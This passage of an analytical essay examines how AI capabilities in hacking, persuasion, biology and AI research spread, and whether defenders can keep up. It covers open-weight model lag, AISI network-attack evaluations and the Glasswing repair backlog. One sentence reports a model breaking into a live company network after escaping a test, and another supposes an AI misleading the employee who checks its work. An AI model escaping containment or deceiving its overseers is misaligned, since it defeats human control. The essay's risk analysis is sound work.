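All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. That estimate may be too high, because people who run private tests often rent open-weight models from outside companies, which may serve them in a degraded form. The gap may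 also be larger than the figures show because leading developers keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't include them in an index.

General indexes can also hide differences between skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older on this test. AISI treats the second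 result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no defenders fighting back.

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the buffer for hacking seems to have shortened. Other estimates for 2026 fall within or near the new range. The firm Lyptus Research puts open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill.

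Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, shows that a system can lag much further in one skill than in another. On Raschka's general index, it was 95 days behind at its release. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading US models did so in 20 cases. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the US models averaged 28.5.

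American officials accuse Moonshot of *distillation*, which is training a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder's explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so any answers Moonshot collected would have taught its model little about hacking. This is speculation, and several Chinese companies deny the practice. If the explanation is correct, the buffer can be longer for a skill that developers withhold than for one available to every customer.

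TheSize of the capability gap depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag in months. Lyptus estimates that the length of hacking task AI can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models lag by the same 5.7 months, they can handle tasks about half as long as the leading models can. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks only a quarter as long.

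The lag may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American controls on renting chips and stronger protection against distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. The article doesn't explain the nine-month estimate, so it is better evidence that the lag will grow than of how much it will grow.

### Catching up costs less than going first

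If a skill spread only through falling training costs, the wait would be much longer, at least for developers with small budgets. The estimates that Pilz and colleagues collected vary. One study of image recognition found that between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed result about every 15 months, a total reduction of 97.7%. A later study that ran to 2022 found a halving every nine months. Meanwhile, the computation that chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years. Combining that with the faster estimate for algorithms gives a halving of total cost every six or seven months, roughly the rate implied by the fall from $1,000 to $5.

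At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about three and a half years to catch up. The measured lag for the best open-weight models is only months, partly because the companies that train them have far more than a hundredth of the leader's budget. Once they have trained a model, everyone else can use it for the cost of running it.

Matching a leading model also seems to take less computation than building it first. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5 on the index, a gap too small to distinguish them. These figures imply that the computation needed to reach that level halved every seven weeks, but I would not rely on that rate, because Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative,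 and a follower can copy methods or answers that the leader had to discover.

The price of using a skill falls unevenly too. AISI compared pairs of models by their cost on hacking tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model of similar skill released four months earlier. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The price fell by a factor of about 2.5 in the first pair and 45 in the second. These are advertised prices, which depend on what companies choose to charge. DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.5 only on the short tasks, and fell well behind it in the simulated network.

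### Access and use

Even when the lag in access is short, some defenders may get a powerful model no earlier than criminals do. Developers now give some of their strongest models to selected customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Barry's lag of six to seven months suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Still, the first such model that organisations outside the selected group could use freely may have been one that criminals could download on the same day.

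Even an organisation with early access may take years to benefit, because a better model doesn't speed up the steps needed to adopt it. Suppose a town hospital replaces its security system only every three years, when a contract ends. It also has to find the money, train its staff and check that the new system doesn't interrupt medical equipment. Pilz and colleagues add that some AI defences need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which a cautious hospital may refuse.

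Attackers also need time to learn, but one capable group that starts on the day of a release is enough to threaten hospitals. An attacker looking for any weak target needs only one success, so the risk depends on how the fastest attacker's lag compares with the slowest defender's.

A rough calculation shows how much these delays can matter. Suppose the strength of the best models doubles every six months, attackers use models four months behind the best, and a hospital's defences rely on models two years behind. The attackers' tools are then 20 months newer and about ten times as strong. If the hospital cuts its delay to one year, they are about 2.5 times as strong. If attackers instead have to wait another four months, they are about six times as strong. Cutting a month from the hospital's delay has the same effect as adding a month to the attackers' delay, but the hospital has far more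 months it could cut. The calculation ignores protections that don't depend on AI, such as backups, so it probably makes the hospital look weaker than it is.

Of the two lags, the lag in use determines when the power threshold moves, because protection adds to D, the opposition's strength in the contest formulas, only once defenders have put it into operation. Similarly, rival AI systems oppose an attacker only if somebody runs them where they can interfere. Attackers' access determines only how many of them are above the threshold. If a skill reaches attackers in four months but takes three years to enter defenders' daily practice, then for most of the time in between, many more people are above a threshold that has barely moved.

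The delay in use is shorter where one organisation can act for many people. Mozilla can protect some 200 million Firefox users by sending out an update. But there is still a gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could develop an attack during that gap for about $1,000.

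## How defenders turn access into protection: the case of hacking

Firefox users get repairs quickly because Mozilla looks for flaws in its own program, fixes them and sends out the update. Most software has no single owner who does all of this. A volunteer may maintain code that hundreds of companies build into their products, and a hospital may run one of those products without knowing it contains that code. An intruder can exploit a flaw in the code until someone finds it, confirms it and tells the volunteer, the volunteer fixes it, and the hospital installs the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still have to do most of the other steps.

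### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, shows where the delays occur. After one month, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

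Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By 2 November 2026, it had listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms check these by reproducing each problem, judging how serious it is and writing a report for the software's maintainers. They had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

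Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at their request, so the maintainers have to check these themselves. Many already have too much to check, partly because other people send them poor bug reports written by AI. Some asked Anthropic to slow down so they would have time to write fixes.

The backlog of repairs has grown since May. The earlier figures in this table come from a previous version of Anthropic's page, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a mailing list about open-source security.

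| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. The number of flaws awaiting repair tripled, even though the share repaired doubled.

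In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair. That average could only count repaired flaws, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported had no known repair. The November figures suggest a much longer wait. Even if all 629 repairs had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have had no known repair more than five months later. Some of the reports were probably false alarms or problems that maintainers chose not to fix, and Anthropic may miss unannounced repairs. But some of the 629 repairs presumably went to later reports, so the wait for many flaws seems to be months.

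Companies can repair their own code faster than open-source projects can. Anthropic sells a tool, Claude Security, that scans a customer's programs and proposes repairs. In the tool's first three weeks, Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. More help for the volunteers might therefore protect open-source users better than a model that finds more flaws.

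A repair also protects only the people who install it. By convention, the finder of a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovering it or, if a repair comes out sooner, about 45 days after the repair. Users may therefore have about six weeks to update before the details are public. A hospital that installs updates every three months could be six weeks late. Even updating within six weeks may be too slow, since GLM-5.3 could develop an attack from a published repair for about $1,000. Anthropic says that users often take a long time to install repairs but doesn't say how long, and its count of 629 includes repairs that few users may have installed.

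Some weaknesses come from how an organisation has set up its systems, so the software maker can't fix them with an update. Each organisation has to check its own settings. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust its data without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic does keep a public ledger, but did not update it from 22 May until around the beginning of September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

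The ledger addresses part of Schneier's complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This makes it hard to change a finding afterwards. It doesn't prove when Anthropic made the finding, because the dates come from the company's own records, and it doesn't show how many users are safe. Anthropic and Schneier largely agree about the shortage of repairs, though.

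OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, it gives vetted security organisations, researchers and infrastructure maintainers a less restricted version of the model GPT-6 Astra. They can use it to confirm flaws, study malicious software and design ways to detect attacks. Help with confirming flaws could be especially useful, since many of Glasswing's findings are still waiting to be confirmed. But a list of permitted uses doesn't show how many flaws Daybreak's members have repaired, so it is weak evidence that the programme has made anyone safer.

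### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Repairing flaws is only one way to make hacking less useful to an attacker. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines *adaptation* as changes in society that reduce the harm expected from an AI capability, given how far it has spread. The paper traces harm through a chain of events: developers create a capability, it becomes available to others, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows.

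Restrictions on AI limit the development and spread of a capability. Adaptation acts later, on the use of that capability and the harm that follows. *Avoidance* makes dangerous use less likely by making it harder or more costly. *Defence* makes dangerous use less likely to succeed. *Remedy* limits the damage if it does succeed.

One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. International agreements on tracing and prosecuting attackers would count as avoidance, AI tools that find and repair flaws would count as defence, and backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting an electricity grid would count as remedies. Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples to prompt ideas and make no claim about which would work best.

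Such measures affect the power threshold in different ways. Repairing flaws raises the skill an attacker needs to enter a hospital's network. Keeping tested backups doesn't make the network harder to enter, but it raises the skill needed to extort a ransom. The threat of prison changes neither skill level. It only deters some of the people who have the skill, and it may do nothing to deter an AI system that acts on its own.

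In December 2026, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave advice that covers more than one of these categories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he told organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. He also said they should deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and be able to isolate and recover a system after a break-in while keeping critical services running.

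Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Much of it requires no AI, and an organisation can disconnect an old system without waiting for a volunteer to repair it. So a town hospital could raise the level of capability needed to attack it even if it never got access to a leading model. It would still need staff who know which systems it has and which it can do without.

Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons why people may not take useful measures. Those who need to act may not understand the danger, may lack money or technical skill, or may need to coordinate with other countries. Society took decades to act against smoking even after people widely understood its effects.

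They also recommend that developers release powerful models in stages, which would lengthen what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Project Glasswing is one such release. Defenders lose much of the benefit if they still haven't made most of the repairs when a similar model becomes widely available.

### Why attackers may gain first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding software flaws, this helps attackers at first and defenders later. They study *zero days*, flaws that the people who make and use a program don't know about.

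In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, the defender finds D, and each side's finds are random and independent of the other's. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. For values of A and D up to N, the expected number of usable flaws is:

S = A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker's extra searching mostly turns up ones that are already useless.

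Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter one. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications along the German border, did not extend along the border with Belgium, and Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War took advantage of the gap.

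The model also gives a power threshold. To expect at least one usable flaw, the attacker has to find this many:

T = N / (N − D)

With 100 flaws, the threshold is 2 when the defender has found 50 of them, 10 when the defender has found 90, and 100 when the defender has found 99. Going from 90 to 99 takes only a tenth more work but raises the threshold tenfold. In the ratio form, a tenth more defence always raises the threshold by a tenth. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, defenders may see little benefit from their work until they have nearly finished.

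Defenders may never get that far, because the model assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. In practice, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. The model also assumes that what one side finds doesn't depend on what the other finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders by leaving attackers with fewer flaws that defenders haven't already found. But the three leading AI models in Echo's small test found few of the same flaws, so this may help only slightly when the two sides use different models.

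The assumption that seems most at odds with the Glasswing figures is that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. The model can allow for delays by counting only the share of found flaws, f, for which users have installed a repair:

T = N / (N − f × D)

If the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws and users have installed repairs for all 90, the threshold is 10. If they have installed repairs for half of those, it is 1.8. In November, 12% of Glasswing's open-source reports had a known repair. If users had installed repairs for that share of the 90 flaws, the threshold would be 1.1, hardly better than if the defender had found nothing. The share should rise as maintainers work through the reports, but a defender that finds flaws ten times faster and repairs them at the old rate gets little extra protection.

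Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect every kind of contest to turn in the defender's favour. If an attacker fires more missiles at a ship and the ship fires more interceptors, more missiles will probably get through, because some interceptors miss and the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. The defender gains in the end only if it can cover every way in. That may be possible when the ways in are flaws in one program, but it seems less likely when they include tricking a hospital's staff into giving an intruder access, a problem Garfinkel and Dafoe leave to future work.

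### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only part of breaking into an organisation, since an intruder usually has to get through several systems to reach anything valuable. AISI tests whether models can do this on simulated company networks. One of these, which AISI later used to compare open-weight models, involves 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

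A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed, in three of ten attempts. AISI limited how much text the models could read and write in each attempt, and expected them to do better with a higher limit.

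These networks were easy targets in other ways. AISI gave the models network access at the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside. The networks had no security staff defending them and no defensive tools, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

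Active defenders could make an attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. An attack would then get through all the steps without being stopped 19% of the time, so a model that succeeds in 60% of attempts on an unwatched network would succeed in about 12%. If the team's chance at each step is 1%, the model would succeed in about 43%. A real intruder might also act more quietly than one that has no reason to hide, or finish before anyone responds.

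AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It spent five months on this and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168.

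Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but still no people or AI systems to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and turned off a Windows security feature, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

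Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

Other evidence suggests that active defenders remain a serious obstacle. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Since the same model later succeeded against Zero Energy, "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% at evasion, almost the same as the older model's 51%. If those tasks are a good guide to hiding from a security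 team, the newer model was much better at intrusion only on systems that nobody was monitoring.

According to Epoch AI, some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. This is a reason not to treat test results as forecasts of attacks. But it is weak evidence that the defences themselves are strong, because attackers may need time to learn to use a new model and safeguards may have stopped some of them.

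### Well-maintained and neglected targets

For a well-maintained program, the power threshold has probably risen. An attacker who searches Firefox with a model from early 2026 should now find fewer usable flaws, because Mozilla has fixed hundreds of them and most users receive the fixes soon after. The size of the rise depends on how many flaws remain. If the 271 that Mozilla fixed were nearly all of them, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies a large rise. If thousands remain, the rise is small, and attackers with newer models may already have offset it.

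AISI's tests give a rough measure of how much stronger controls help a well-maintained network. Mythos Preview completed the weakly defended network in April. The controls in Zero Energy stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular was testing by September. So the controls seem to have raised the threshold for a successful attack by roughly five months of AI progress. The figure could be higher, since the mistake in the setup made Zero Energy easier, or lower, since AISI did not test every model released in between. A good security team would presumably raise the threshold further, but AISI's simulations did not include one.

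The level of AI capability needed to break into a neglected network has hardly changed, because its owner has not installed the repairs that Glasswing produced and may have no one watching for intruders. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026, including one company's live network that a model entered after escaping a test. These break-ins suggest that weak defences also exist outside simulations.

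These organisations now face more attackers who can reach the threshold. A small company with old software may have been safe for years because few skilled people thought it worth their time. When 15 hours of work costs $168, an attacker needs much less reason to choose it. For now, the safeguards on closed models hinder some attackers. But AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. If that gap persists, anyone could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill about four to seven months after Astra's release, and could probably remove any safeguards its developer had added.

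## Which other skills lose their advantage as they spread

Hackers and defenders need much the same skill, because whoever finds a flaw can exploit it or repair it. A defender with a good enough model can therefore make the attacker's model less useful, even if the repairs take months. People who use AI for persuasion, biological weapons work, AI research or strategy face different opponents. Some of those opponents would gain little from having the same skill, while others would gain a lot but perhaps too late.

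### Persuasion

Persuaders compete with rivals for the same audience, and the audience can resist. Human persuaders already seem to be losing to AI, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a model or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured how much further these participants' ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

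The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, moved people by 6.9 points, while the AI models moved them by about 13. Later, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then moved people by 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

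The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

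A messaging platform could counter AI persuasion without any persuasive skill by limiting how much and how fast a model writes. Batch auctions would similarly remove most of the advantage of speed in high-frequency trading. But the limit would only affect models that the platform could identify, and a persuader could evade it by posing as many different people.

The AI was also better at raising money. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

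All the participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and many voters would not give a campaign 14 minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also found no evidence that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, persuaded people more than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, which is cheaper. A campaign that can show a video to millions of people may gain little from a chatbot that few of them will talk to.

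### When both sides have persuasive AI

Suppose one campaign uses AI and its rival uses elite debaters, and both reach the same voter. If their effects add up, the voter moves about 4.6 points towards the first campaign. Once the rival has an equally good model, the two effects cancel, so neither campaign has an advantage even though each model is as persuasive as before.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, because each of their participants talked to only one persuader at a time about a proposal. Experiments in which two opposing AI persuaders talk to the same voter seem to be rare or nonexistent. The nearest evidence is about factual beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the effect. This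 supports the idea that opposing messages can cancel out, at least when the second message is true and reaches the same person.

In other experiments, two debaters argued opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19. A single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, reduced the judges' accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7% when it disagreed with their initial view. Among judges who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Judges did better when they heard two AI debaters on opposite sides, especially judges with mainstream views.

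The opponent has to be competent, though. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked judges to answer questions about a story with help from debaters who had read it. The judges were right 84% of the time with two human debaters and 74% with a single human adviser. With AI, they were right 78% of the time with two debaters and 80% with a single adviser, so the second AI gave no benefit. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much evidence as the humans did, and about a third of what they quoted was repetition. Current models would probably argue better, but the result suggests that a much weaker opponent may be little better than none.

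A rival with a good model can produce counterarguments quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among people who held conspiracy theories about these events, those who talked to a model about them ended up believing them less than those who read a fact sheet or discussed something else. Counterarguments don't have to be installed, as software fixes do, so they can take effect much sooner.

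Persuasion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the policy experiments five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that reaches voters just before an election may therefore beat an equally persuasive one that reached them months earlier. Talking to voters repeatedly might also help, but the experiments don't show whether the effects would build up.

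All of this assumes that a rival knows whom to answer. Otherwise, a skill can be available to everyone and still meet no opposition. A campaign cannot reply to a private conversation it has never heard about, and the target of a fraud usually has nobody arguing the other side. If an AI system tries to mislead the employee who checks its work, that employee is in the same position as the fraud target, unless the employer has arranged for a second system to challenge the first.

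People without an advocate have to rely on their own resistance, and the evidence on how to strengthen it is mixed:

- In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings reduced the effect of AI persuasion by about 2 points. Without a warning, people moved 8.4 points.
- *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive, while simply labelling it as AI had little effect.
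- In *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar disclosure did not detectably weaken a model's effect on belief in conspiracy theories. The effect did shrink when the model had to argue without evidence.

The last experiment used AI to correct false beliefs, so participants may have had less reason to resist it than people who talk to a political campaign. The audience doesn't gain any persuasive skill from these warnings. A voter could ask another model for the opposing case, but would first have to suspect that one existed.

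Even if every campaign had the same models, power might shift to the companies that supply them or to the campaigns that reach the most people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers could decide which positions the models will argue for. They also note that the number of people a message reaches tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is. A campaign with more money or a larger mailing list could therefore still beat an equally skilled rival.

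As persuasive AI spreads, the level of capability that confers power probably rises in public contests, such as elections, where both sides can reach the same people. It probably changes much less for deceiving someone in private.

### Biological weapons work

Health services, vaccine makers, police and suppliers of materials work against anyone trying to make a dangerous virus, but knowing how to make one helps them only partly. Other people who can make such a virus do not hinder the attempt.

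The work itself is also difficult, and the best public evidence on how much easier AI makes it is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no scientific instructions. All could search the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the participants worked with a virus that researchers use to deliver genes into cells.

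The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On individual tasks, the AI group usually did a little better. For example, 68.8% grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the other group. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimate that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and some harm. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge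 benefit from those models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but might also use AI better than the participants did. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may explain laboratory work better or help people use automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

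The low success rate in both groups suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the task. In the contest formula that includes nature, this means a large s, which other people's access to the same models does not change. Better models could help more novices reach the level they need without changing that level.

Knowledge could help defenders design a vaccine or drug, but design is only the first step. Trials have to follow people long enough to see whether the product protects them, and rare side effects show up only in large groups. Manufacturers then need suitable factories and have to test each batch. Health services need transport, storage and staff, and people have to agree to take the product. Better AI might help plan each of these steps, but immunity would still take time to develop and factories would still take time to build.

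Suppose design takes one month, trials take six, manufacture takes three and distribution takes five. If AI cuts design to a day, protection arrives after 14 months instead of 15. An outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every two weeks would pass a million infections in about six months. In this example, a defender knowing as much as the attacker makes almost no difference to who gets infected in the first wave.

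An attacker using a biological weapon can skip most of the defender's work. A vaccine must be safe for millions of healthy people, and someone has to deliver every dose. The attacker doesn't have to make the weapon safe, and if the disease is contagious, the people who catch it spread it.

Defenders can do more before an attack. Toner's examples include stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, neither of which requires knowing which disease is coming. These measures can raise the power threshold, but they take years of public spending and cooperation between companies. Giving everyone a better biology model would not automatically produce them.

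Wider access could still increase the danger, because more people may try. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the harm to expect from misuse in a year by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If ten times as many people try and the other two numbers stay the same, the expected harm is ten times as large. Anterola and colleagues could estimate the numbers roughly for hacking, but they found the public evidence on biology too thin to support any estimates. Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence about novices' chance of success, but not about how many people would try or how well countermeasures would limit the harm.

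### AI research

A model that writes good code speeds up AI research for any developer who runs it, including the leading developer's competitors. But the leader also benefits, and may use each improvement to make the next one sooner.

Suppose two developers start with equally capable AIs. The leader's AI improves by 10% a month on some measure of research ability, and the follower's by 7%. After a year, the leader's AI is 3.14 times as good as at the start and the follower's is 2.25 times as good, so the leader is 39% ahead. After two years, it is 94% ahead. Giving both developers the same new research tool could widen the gap. If the tool speeds up each developer's progress by a tenth, to 11% and 7.7% a month, the leader is 44% ahead after one year instead of 39%.

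Copying would limit the gap. If a follower can always match what the leader had four months earlier, the leader can never get more than 46% ahead, because that is how much it improves in four months. At the original rates, a follower working alone would fall that far behind after about 14 months, and from then on it would do better to copy. If the leader improved by 20% a month, the limit would rise to 107%. And if the leader stopped releasing its best models, the follower might have nothing recent to copy.

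How fast the leader can go depends partly on how much AI contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a loop. More capable AI adds to research effort, research makes training algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms produce more capable AI. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. This happens if:

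r × e × c > 1

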